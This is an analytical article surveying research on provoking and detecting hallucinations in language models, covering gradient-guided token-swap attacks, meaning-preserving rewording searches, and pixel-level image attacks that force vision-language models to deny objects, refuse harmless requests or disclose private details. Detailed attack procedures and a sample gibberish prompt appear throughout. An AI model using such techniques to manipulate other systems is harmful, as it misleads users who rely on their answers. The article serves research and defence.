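# Triggering hallucinations in language models deliberately, and measuring them as distribution shifts

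## Hallucination, adversarial prompts and the meanings of distribution shift

A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false or unsupported by its source. Rewording a prompt can be enough to cause this. If a user asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p, a model will normally answer 12. If the user asks the same question as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the same model might give a wrong number and a confident explanation for it. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers this pair only as an illustration, but it also measures the effect. The experiment used 347 multiple-choice questions on which all seven test models gave the correct option the highest probability, and another model reworded them without changing their meaning. Within 30 tries, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, chose a wrong option and defended it with a hallucinated explanation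 on 10% of the original questions and 37% of the reworded ones.

Some researchers provoke hallucinations on purpose to find out what causes them. Others try to recognise them from changes in probability distributions or in a model's internal states. This work has produced five accounts of what a hallucination is, and they do not fit together easily. In the first, it is an adversarial example, meaning an output that a carefully chosen input can force. In the second, it is an ordinary error on an unfamiliar question. Other researchers look for it in how representations change between a model's layers, or in a failed internal check on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. In the fifth account, it is over-compliance, which means doing what the user seems to want even when the result is untrue or unsafe. The underlying dispute is about whether hallucination is a distinct behaviour with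 its own signal inside the model, and whether it can be reduced without changing the model's other behaviour.

### False, unfaithful, or both

A factuality hallucination is a claim that contradicts facts about the world or that nobody can verify. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example of each: a model naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia (the capital is Riyadh), and a model naming Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars. An intrinsic hallucination is unfaithful to a text in the prompt, whether or not that text is true.

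Faithfulness to the source and factual accuracy don't always coincide. If a user asks for a summary of a passage that gives the capital of Saudi Arabia as Jeddah, a summary that repeats "Jeddah" is faithful but false. Silently changing it to "Riyadh" makes the summary true but unfaithful, so it counts as an intrinsic hallucination even though the reader ends up better informed. Additions can be unfaithful too. In another of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be right but is missing from the source. They call this kind of addition "extrinsic" and keep "intrinsic" for outright contradictions. The wider sense of "intrinsic" covers both, because the source doesn't support the output in either case.

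Some taxonomies are broader. The one that Alansari and Luqman adopt also counts ignored instructions and faulty arithmetic as unfaithfulness, so under it a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50 has hallucinated. The "hallucination rates" in two studies can therefore cover quite different errors.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics and penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses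 that were not correct, including abstentions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, with a net score of 46. If the net score is correct minus incorrect answers, Fable 5.1 answered about 22 questions in every hundred wrongly, which is around seven in ten of those it did not get right. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Models are not fully reliable on easy questions either. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

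### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in view:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

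A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.45, the product of the two. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error tends to affect the rest of the answer. Liang and colleagues exploit this with a search that only tries to make one wrong option letter more probable. They found that explanations following a wrong letter are usually hallucinated. Errors can also arise in the selection step, because systems often draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A model whose most likely answer is correct will therefore still sometimes give a wrong one, which is presumably why Qwen-2.5-7B failed on some of the original questions.

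Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the possible tokens, measures how spread out a distribution is. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give about 0.19 bits. Many hallucination detectors treat high entropy as a warning, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it is making something up. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) notes that such detectors often do badly because models tend to stay highly confident while they hallucinate. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours a continuation, which may still be false.

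The model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token, updates it and passes it on. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there. Attention is the part of a layer that mixes information between tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier token and adds in that token's information in proportion to the weight. In the algebra question, attention lets the number 24 influence the position where the answer begins. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last layer.

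Some detectors use hidden states directly. Chatterjee and colleagues built one that measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of key tokens in the prompt and those of key tokens in the answer, all taken from one layer. Their measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is zero exactly when two variables are statistically independent, given a suitable function for comparing vectors. A low value suggests that the answer has little connection to the question, and the detector flags it as a possible hallucination.

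The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a random hallucination above a random correct answer. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucination has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings with a correct answer (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A good AUROC doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, or explain why the detector ranks answers as it does, which is the harder problem.

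### Adversarial prompts and access to the model

The idea of an adversarial example comes from computer vision. An attacker alters an image so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, but the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Formally, the attacker searches the valid images within a small distance of the original for the one that brings the classifier's output closest to a chosen wrong class.

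Applying this to text takes care because there is no obvious way to measure whether two prompts are close. Changing 2p to 3p in the algebra question alters one character but changes the correct answer from 12 to 8. Liang and colleagues therefore require semantic equivalence, meaning that each prompt entails the other and both have the same correct answer. They also require the new prompt to read like something a person would write. Many earlier attacks don't meet these requirements. Some insert gibberish, including attacks that use gradients to choose tokens. Some change the question, as in the 3p case. Others order the model to "respond falsely", and Liang and colleagues object that a model that does so is only following instructions. Their objection seems right for an explicit order, but it is less clear for a prompt that only suggests a false answer, where following instructions is hard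 to distinguish from hallucinating.

What an attacker can do depends on access:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights, and so can read hidden states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.
- With grey-box access the attacker sees some output probabilities but nothing internal. Liang and colleagues' search needs only this much from its target. One model proposes rewordings, the search keeps those that make the wrong option more probable, and a second model throws out any that change the meaning.
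- With black-box access the attacker sees only the text that comes back.

Limited access also restricts which explanations of hallucination outsiders can test, because they can examine hidden states only in models with downloadable weights. Chatterjee and colleagues, for instance, worked with open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. It is usually unclear whether such findings carry over to the largest commercial systems.

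### Four meanings of "distribution shift"

Papers on hallucination use "distribution shift", or just "shift", for at least four different comparisons.

| Term | What is being compared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift | The prompts a model receives, and the data its developers trained it on | A model that learned mostly from English text gets questions in a rare dialect |
| Layer shift | A token's hidden state at one layer, and at a later layer | The vector for "p" changes sharply between layer 10 and layer 20 |
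| Detector shift | The data on which developers trained a hallucination detector, and the data on which they use it | A detector that learned from trivia answers now checks medical summaries |
| Output shift | A model's output probabilities before and after a change to its prompt or context | A rewording raises the probability of a wrong option from 2% to 40% |

Each of these comparisons requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common one is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If all the mass is at 0 and half of it must move to 3, the distance is 1.5. HalluShift, a detector based on layer shift, uses this measure among others.

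Evidence about one kind of shift is not evidence about another. Liang and colleagues measured an output shift, the rise in the log-probability of the wrong option after rewording. It was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, which initially gave that option little probability. The study does not settle whether the reworded questions also lay further from the training data. For the three target models where the figures allow a direct comparison, the rewordings scored about as natural as the originals under GPT-2, an older model, which suggests they did not. But the rewordings were also usually longer and used a more varied vocabulary. The experiment gives no evidence about layer shift, because the researchers did not examine hidden states.

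Detector shift is easy to misread in a similar way. Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors which compare the meanings of texts using vector representations can get worse on unfamiliar domains and on languages with little training data. AUROC can therefore fall in a new domain because the detector has become less accurate, even if the model is hallucinating no more than before.

### Separable and controllable

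Hallucination is separable if some internal signal or mechanism varies with hallucination itself and does not merely follow difficulty, topic or compliance. Difficulty is the most obvious confounder, because hard questions draw more false answers and a detector that measures only difficulty can therefore reach a respectable AUROC. A fairer test compares true and false answers to equally hard questions, or to the same question asked many times. If the false answers in a dataset cluster in one topic, such as chemistry, the detector can learn to recognise that topic instead of hallucination. A signal that follows compliance, the model's tendency to go along with the user, should also appear when the model accepts a mistaken correction or carries out a harmful request. If it does, it is not specific to hallucination.

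A signal could pass all of those checks and still play no part in producing the false answer. To test whether hallucination is controllable, researchers therefore have to change something and measure whether the rate of hallucination rises or falls. One way is steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs. Control does not require a known signal. For example, instructing a model to abstain when unsure may reduce false answers even if no one has located a mechanism.

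Selective control is much harder to show, because other behaviour has to stay the same. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. As a result, it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Reversing that change would reduce hallucinations, but it would also reduce correct answers. A claim of selective control therefore needs counts of correct answers, false answers and abstentions, as well as tests of whatever else the intervention might have affected.

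## The view that hallucinations are adversarial examples

The idea that hallucinations are adversarial examples goes back to *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023). Yao and colleagues looked for hallucinations in reply to prompts that resemble nothing in the training data, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the training data itself or a model's habit of falling back on memorised passages. They found that Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, gave the same false answer to a slightly altered question and to apparent gibberish. They concluded that hallucination may be "another view of adversarial examples" and a fundamental characteristic of language models. Their subtitle, *Hallucinations are not Bugs, but Features as Adversarial Examples*, echoes a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial examples in general.

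The case rests on an attack, which works, and on a theorem, which is true but proves much less than the conclusion needs.

### How the attack works

The attacker takes a question that the model answers correctly and invents a false answer by changing the subject, predicate or object of the true one. For a question about the 2020 US presidential election, the false answer was that Donald Trump won. The attack then searches for the prompt x that makes this chosen answer ỹ as probable as possible:

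x̃ = argmax over x of log P(ỹ | x)

A prompt consists of whole tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts as with an image. The search uses gradients to guess which swaps are worth trying. Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding. If the token at position i has embedding e_i, the estimated gain from replacing it with a token whose embedding is e_new is

(e_new − e_i) · ∇ log P(ỹ | x)

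where the gradient is taken with respect to e_i. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1). A swap that moves the embedding by (1, 0) has an estimated gain of 2, and one that moves it by (0, 1) has an estimated gain of −1, so the search prefers the first. The estimate is only reliable for small moves and most swaps are large ones, which is why the attack also runs the model on a sample of candidates.

In each round, the attack keeps the 256 most promising replacements for every position. For a prompt of 20 tokens, this gives 5,120 possible one-token changes. The attack draws 1,024 of them at random, computes the actual log-probability of the false answer for each, and carries the best prompt into the next round. It stops when the model gives the false answer or the rounds run out. The attack requires white-box access.

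Yao and colleagues ran the attack in two modes. The "weak semantic" mode starts from the real question, allows up to 128 rounds and limits how many tokens may change. They used this limit as a proxy for preserving the question's meaning, which they had no good automatic way to measure. The "out-of-distribution" mode starts from 20 random tokens, allows up to 1,000 rounds and lets any number of tokens change. It produced the prompt "Elect doncmaz Howard pourvisor American party result South resulted turnoathon", to which Vicuna-7B replied that Trump had won in 2020.

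### How much the success rates show

Human judges decided whether each reply matched the chosen false answer. The other model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, resisted the attack better. The last column of the table is an inference, explained below.

| Starting point | Model | Success rate | Successes, if there were 26 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real question | Vicuna-7B | 92.31% | 24 |
| 20 random tokens | Vicuna-7B | 80.77% | 21 |
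| Real question | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 53.85% | 14 |
| 10 random tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 23.08% | 6 |
| 20 random tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 30.77% | 8 |
| 30 random tokens | LLaMA2-7B-chat | 65.38% | 17 |

Every rate is a multiple of 1/26, and 26 is the smallest test set that fits them all. The printed examples also suggest a set of 26. Those for Vicuna-7B include 26 altered questions, one of them (about the author of the Narnia books) printed twice. Those for LLaMA2 include 14 altered questions and eight random-token prompts, which match the numbers of successes that the rates imply for a set of 26. A larger set, such as 52, would also fit the percentages.

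If the set did have 26 questions, each one accounts for almost four percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for eight successes runs from about 17% to 50%. Going from 10 to 20 random tokens added two successes, while going from 20 to 30 added nine, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yao and colleagues say the larger increase occurred because the search had more positions to change, which seems right.

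The reported success rate of 80.77% for random-token prompts on Vicuna-7B is hard to reconcile with the printed examples. Of the 21 prompts shown, at least nine drew a reply that was true or that asked for clarification. One reply correctly named Martin Luther King Jr., and another apologised and asked what the user meant. If the full set had 26 prompts, nine failures would cap the success rate at 65%. Perhaps the set was larger, the printed prompts came from a different run, or the judges were too lenient in counting replies as hallucinations.

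Some of LLaMA2's 14 altered questions are weak evidence too. The model got the question about the equator wrong even before the attack, which only changed its answer from the South Pole to the Prime Meridian. Another "false" answer was that the new millennium began in 2001, which is correct on a strict reading of the calendar. In two other cases, the model gave the false answer and immediately corrected it. It named Charles Dickens as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that the author was Shakespeare instead. It also called Napoleon the 16th US president, then explained that he had never held the office. Without these four cases, the rate would be 10 out of 26, or 38%.

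The retractions are the most informative of the four. The search had raised the probability of one particular sentence, but it had not erased the model's knowledge of the subject. The model used that knowledge again a few words later, once the sentence was over.

### The first-token entropy defence

Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence that computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of its reply and refuses to answer if the entropy is too high. At a threshold of 1.6, the system answered all the normal questions, but it refused only 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the random-token prompts. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but start to block normal questions.

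Entropy at the first word probably measures uncertainty about how to start a reply to a garbled prompt rather than uncertainty about who founded Apple, since "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs" and "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller" begin with the same word. The experiment can't show whether the entropy reflects hallucination or the garbled prompt, because it compared attacks only with normal questions that the model answered correctly. It would also need normal questions that the model gets wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues noted that models often stay confident when they hallucinate in such cases, and this defence would let those answers through.

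### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 of *LLM Lies* is the claim that an attacker can get any output from an attention block by changing its input in continuous space. The output of the block at position i is a weighted average:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V e_j, where Σ_j A_ij = 1

Here e_j is the embedding of the j-th token, W_V is a matrix learned in training, and A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The product W_V e_j is called the token's value vector. To produce the value vector of some target token t, the attacker adds e_t − e_j to each embedding. Every position now holds e_t, and therefore

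o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V e_t = W_V e_t

The attention weights also change, but they still add up to 1, so a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. For example, three tokens with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a weighted average of (0.7, 0.5). If all three value vectors become (0, 1), the average is (0, 1) whatever the weights are.

The algebra is correct, but the construction is close to trivial because it replaces every word in the prompt with the target word. An attacker could do roughly the same thing by typing "Barry" over and over. To reach a vector that is not the value vector of any real token, the attacker would need embeddings that no real token has, and nobody can type those. Yao and colleagues recognise this gap between continuous embeddings and discrete tokens, and use the gradient search to bridge it.

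The theorem also covers only one simplified attention block. A real model adds each block's output to that block's input, normalises the result and repeats this over many layers. Producing W_V e_t in one block therefore does not guarantee that the model will write t, let alone a whole false sentence.

Experimental evidence supports a broader claim. By setting the embeddings freely, Yao and colleagues could make Vicuna-7B output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The other 45 or so were rarely used.

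Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, later gave a much stricter treatment. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They asked which network components are surjective for all parameter settings except a set of measure zero, so that training would be extremely unlikely to land on an exception. Attention on its own fails this test. (There is no contradiction with Theorem 1, which sets the same vector at every position, whereas surjectivity requires every combination of outputs across positions.) GPT-style transformers pass, because they use pre-layer normalisation. In this design, a component f receives a normalised copy of its input x, and the model then adds the original x back:

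g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

The reason is easiest to see when x is a single number. Normalisation keeps the input to f within fixed bounds, so the contribution of f is bounded too, say between −5 and 5. Suppose the attacker wants an output of 100. The output is x plus the contribution of f, so it is at most 100 at x = 95 and at least 100 at x = 105. It changes continuously with x, so it must equal 100 somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for vectors.

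This result fixes the gap in the step from one block to a whole transformer, but it still applies only to continuous inputs. With real tokens, a counting argument rules out the general claim for prompts of a fixed length. If a model always picks its most probable token, each prompt has exactly one reply. There are 32,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens and 32,000³⁰ possible texts of 30 tokens, so the prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the texts. Jiang and Haghtalab add that even when a suitable input exists, an attacker may have no feasible way to find it.

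### From "can be forced" to "inherent"

Even a perfect version of the theorem would apply to true outputs as much as to false ones. The construction that yields "Barry" also yields "Steve", and an attacker could equally force a refusal or a line of poetry. If hallucination were a fundamental characteristic of language models because it can be forced, refusal and poetry would be too. Jiang and Haghtalab make a related point about safety research, that researchers should be careful about judging a model by what unusual inputs can make it produce, since in principle every output has some input that elicits it.

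A better test would measure whether false answers are easier to force than true ones. An experimenter could choose true and false sentences that start out equally improbable, run the same search on both, and compare the number of rounds needed. If there were no difference, the attack would be evidence about control over outputs in general, not about hallucination in particular. Yao and colleagues did not make this comparison.

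Another problem is that many of the prompts contain pieces of the false answer. The altered question about the founder of Apple includes "Barry", and Vicuna-7B answers Barry Diller. The one about the 16th president includes "Napole", and the answer is Napoleon. When LLaMA2 names London as the capital of France, its prompt contains "Londres" and "britannique". The search also filled the random-token prompts with words such as "Vincent", "Lincoln" and "pdumbled" (the last for a question about Harry Potter). Yao and colleagues noticed "Barry" and took it as support for the theorem, because the perturbation moves towards the target. But it also suggests the less interesting explanation that the model is picking up a name from its prompt.

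Other prompts no longer contain the original question. In the one about the start of the Second World War, "when did" has become "where did" and "World War" has become "Worldysis". The one about the first US president now includes something about who became "northern recognized", and Vicuna-7B replies that Abraham Lincoln was the first president and led the Northern states. The reply is false, so it is still a hallucination, but the comparison with adversarial images requires an error produced without changing the question. Liang and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier attacks in general.

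*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) provides some evidence of how much of the success depends on this freedom. The study tested a gradient-guided token-swapping attack called GCG on five small open models, which had to answer questions from a supplied text. The attack could change only the question. An older language model proposed replacements that suited the context, a filter removed those that changed the meaning too much, and a judge model checked that the final question and the original entailed each other.

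Under these rules, GCG succeeded on 0% to 27% of the questions that the models had originally answered faithfully, and on less than 7% in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The successful prompts also read unnaturally. An adapted version of Liang and colleagues' search, in which another model writes the rewordings, did better than GCG in all 15 combinations. PAIR, which also uses model-written rewordings, did better than GCG in 12.

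These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 92.31% for Vicuna-7B. Sharma and colleagues used newer models and a different task, and their search targeted the generic string "Unable to answer" instead of a chosen falsehood. About 40% of GCG's successes were abstentions, in which the model refused, hedged or claimed to lack information that was in the text. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that gradient attacks are much less effective when the question has to keep its meaning.

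Yao and colleagues' best reply would be to accept that the theorem applies to true and false outputs alike, and to argue that this supports their view. Nothing in the architecture ties a model's output to the facts. A model answers correctly about Apple because training made the true sentence probable after ordinary questions, and a strange enough prompt can undo that. They could also point to examples that avoid the problems above. In the altered question about the 2020 election, "me who" has become "meagn" and "IF" has replaced the question mark, but the rest is unchanged. A human reader would still understand the question, and it contains no trace of Trump's name. Vicuna-7B answers that Trump won, although it names Joe Biden when the question is spelled correctly.

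I find this reply convincing for a modest claim, that no architecture of this kind can rule out hallucination by itself.

The argument does not show that ordinary hallucinations have the same cause as forced ones. If the model produces false sentences the same way it produces all others, there may also be no separate hallucination mechanism to find. These experiments don't settle the separate question of whether unfamiliar prompts cause ordinary errors, because their prompts came from a search for ones that trigger hallucinations.

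### Attacks through images

Models that accept images as well as text give an attacker the continuous input that the theorem assumes, because pixel values can change by small amounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such changes to control the output of four open models almost completely in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*.

As in *LLM Lies*, Wang and colleagues maximise the probability of a chosen text, but they adjust the image and leave the question unchanged. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, and under the tightest limit no value could change by more than 4. A standard image attack, projected gradient descent, failed to make LLaVA, one of the four models, output the chosen text exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrote each pixel as a smooth function that always stays within the permitted range, and used an optimiser that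 keeps a running average of past gradients.

For the hallucination test, they asked each model whether an object was present in a picture that did contain it. A denial counted as a hallucination. On clean images, LLaVA wrongly denied the object in 0.34% of cases. With a pixel change of at most 4/255, it did so in 100%. The rates for the other three models rose from between 0.69% and 6.69% to at least 98.97%. (The study describes a sample of 518 images, but the percentages fit 583.)

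These results are far stronger than any for text, and the attack leaves the wording of the question unchanged. They also make the problem of specificity clearer. With the same pixel limit, the method made LLaVA refuse harmless requests in 93.79% of cases and disclose private details in 99.09%. In a separate test, it made models recite the name of a machine-learning conference when asked to describe a picture. Denying that a clock exists is just another output that the attacker can choose. Wang and colleagues report that the attack transfers poorly between model architectures and gets harder as the target text gets longer. Both findings suggest that the perturbation is fitted to one model and one text.

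All the printed examples begin with the forced denial that an object is present, but some continue. After denying that there was an aeroplane, Phi3 described a drone in the sky, and after denying that there was a train, LLaVA described a truck on a dirt road. If the target text ended with the denial, the models supplied these details themselves, perhaps because the details were consistent with the denial. LLaMA2, in contrast, contradicted its earlier text when it corrected itself about Dickens. The altered image may also have changed what the models could recognise, so the examples can't show which explanation is right.

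An attack that doesn't aim for a particular answer is a better test of whether hallucination itself can be increased. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one based on attention sinks, tokens that later tokens attend to very strongly. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of images, up to 73.5% of these sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as commas and articles. The text after a sink tended to match the image less well. The researchers trace this to training examples written by GPT-4 models, which often describe a picture accurately and then drift into general remarks. In their account, a sink marks where the drift begins and passes an incomplete summary of the image to the text that follows.

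The attack is designed to create more sinks. In each round, it finds the generated token whose hidden state at a middle layer is most similar to the average hidden state of the input. It then adjusts the image to make later tokens attend more to that token and to make the token's hidden state resemble the input average up to a set limit. The objective doesn't include a false sentence for the model to produce.

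GPT-4 checked each sentence of the resulting descriptions against human annotations of the image. On clean images, the four open models hallucinated in 53% to 63% of sentences. When the attacker had full access to the model, the largest increase for each model was between 4.9 and 6.5 percentage points. The largest increase for an undefended model came from showing Shikra images optimised on LLaVA-1.5, which raised the share of hallucinated sentences by 10.90 points and the share of hallucinated words by 12.74.

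Random noise raised InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated sentences by at most 0.36 points, while the attack raised it by 5.50. For MiniGPT-4, noise added 5.22 points and the attack added 6.46. The attack therefore has some effect beyond degrading the image, but in MiniGPT-4 that extra effect is small. The tasks differ, but comparing these increases with LLaVA's jump from 0.34% to 100% suggests that most of a hallucination attack's power comes from letting the attacker write the answer.

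Whether attention sinks cause the additional errors is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested OPERA, a decoding method that penalises the attention pattern typical of sinks. On clean images, OPERA reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that contained hallucinations from 58.13% to 43.71%, which fits the theory. But with OPERA in use, the attack raised the rate to 60.78%, a bigger increase than it caused without OPERA. Either OPERA fails to suppress the sinks that the attack creates, or the altered images cause errors in another way.

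Stopping the model just before a sink appears reduces hallucinated content, but it also shortens the descriptions by 45% and lowers their quality scores by 64%, so it is far from selective.

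## The view that hallucinations are ordinary errors on unfamiliar questions

Most hallucinations happen without an attacker. A model has to write something after every prompt, and it often writes something false when its training data contained too little relevant information. If this fully explains hallucinations, they are ordinary prediction errors with no separate mechanism, and they look peculiar only because the model writes them in fluent prose.

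This view grew out of experiments on machine translation, and a mathematical argument now supports it. The argument explains errors about birthdays very well, but it explains less well why a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

### Hallucination in translation models

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers working on translation models were the first to combine provoking hallucinations with studying unfamiliar inputs. These models were small networks that only translated, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the explanations from this work are still used.

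In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues used the word "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". (Later papers usually cite the study under the name of Katherine Lee, another of its authors.) The team inserted an extra token into the source sentence and checked whether the translation changed beyond recognition. Many common variants of the architecture were susceptible. Augmenting the training data made hallucinations significantly rarer, and the networks that hallucinated had distinctive attention patterns.

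Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a version of this test on a German-English model. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model's translation of a sentence scored above 0.09 against a human translation, they added a common word to the front of the source sentence and had the model translate it again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it scored below 0.01 against the old one, which means the two shared almost nothing.

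Raunak and colleagues suspected that the fragile sentences were the ones the model had memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten models on random subsets of the data and compared how well models translated a sentence with and without it in their training set. The memorisation value was the difference in average quality, so a sentence that scored 0.9 with training and 0.2 without had a value of 0.7. They then tried 30 common words on each of the 100 most memorised sentences and on 100 random ones. At least one word triggered a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in only one of the random ones.

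Measuring quality with BLEU gave counts of 42 and two. Measuring it by exact matches to the reference translation gave eight and four, a difference too small to mean much. The memorised sentences were also odd in other ways (one was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam"), so memorisation may not be the only reason their translations failed.

The same study showed that bad training data can cause hallucinations without any change to the input. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training set, about 12% of the total, and tested the models on 21 sentences. When the added pairs matched the same few English sentences with thousands of different German ones, the model hallucinated on nine of the 21, and eight of those outputs were exact copies of an English sentence from the training data. When the added pairs matched the same few German sentences with thousands of different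 English ones, 16 of the 21 outputs were repetitive loops. The model trained without the added pairs did not hallucinate on any of the 21 sentences. Scores on the ordinary test set barely changed, so a developer who checked only average quality would have missed the problem.

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested input shift by training a German-English system on medical texts and giving it software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. Annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1% to 2% on medical texts and 33% to 35% on the other texts. Given a Koranic verse about not listening to those who deny the truth, the model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", which reads like part of a medicine leaflet.

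Wang and Sennrich partly attribute hallucinations to exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong, and it hasn't been trained to recover from mistakes. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation had a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were about equal, so the model probably wouldn't correct a bad start.

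They then used minimum risk training, in which the model learns from translations it writes itself. Training penalizes each translation for differing from the reference and lowers the average penalty, weighted by the translations' probabilities. If two translations have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and penalties of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.69, and moving probability to the second translation reduces it. In the better of two set-ups, this cut hallucinations on unfamiliar texts from 33% to 26%. Quality on medical texts stayed almost the same, so the change was somewhat selective. But exposure bias is probably a minor cause, because most of the hallucinations remained.

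The hallucination rate also rose, from 27% to 39%, when the system searched harder for a probable translation by keeping 50 candidates instead of one. The model assigned these false translations high probability, so random sampling doesn't explain them. Yan, Meng and Zhou later found, in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022), that hallucinations often accompany weaknesses in the part of the network that reads the source, especially its embeddings. This is consistent with the model no longer relying on the source and continuing from the words it has already generated.

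### How to measure an unfamiliar input

A label such as "medical" or "legal" is a crude measure of input shift, since some legal sentences look much like medical ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used the model's hidden states to measure the shift instead. One of their models had learned to summarise news from BBC articles. When they gave it CNN articles, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

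For each text, they averaged the final-layer hidden states of its tokens into a single vector z. They did this for 10,000 training examples and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the results. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This formula divides the squared distance in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and a mean of (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. The point (2, 0) has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both points are two units from the mean, but the training texts' vectors are almost never that far from it in the second dimension.

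Some texts are unusual by any standard, so Ren and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to general web text and subtracted a text's distance from that Gaussian. If web text has the same mean and a variance of 4 in both dimensions, the point (0, 2) has a relative distance of 16 − 1 = 15. The point (6, 0) is at distance 9 from both Gaussians, so its relative distance is 0.

They compared these distances with perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 give a perplexity of 4. The table gives each score's AUROC for picking out texts from the unfamiliar dataset. All three scores use the model's output.

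| Model's task | Unfamiliar dataset | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Summarising | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Translating | Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| Translating | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

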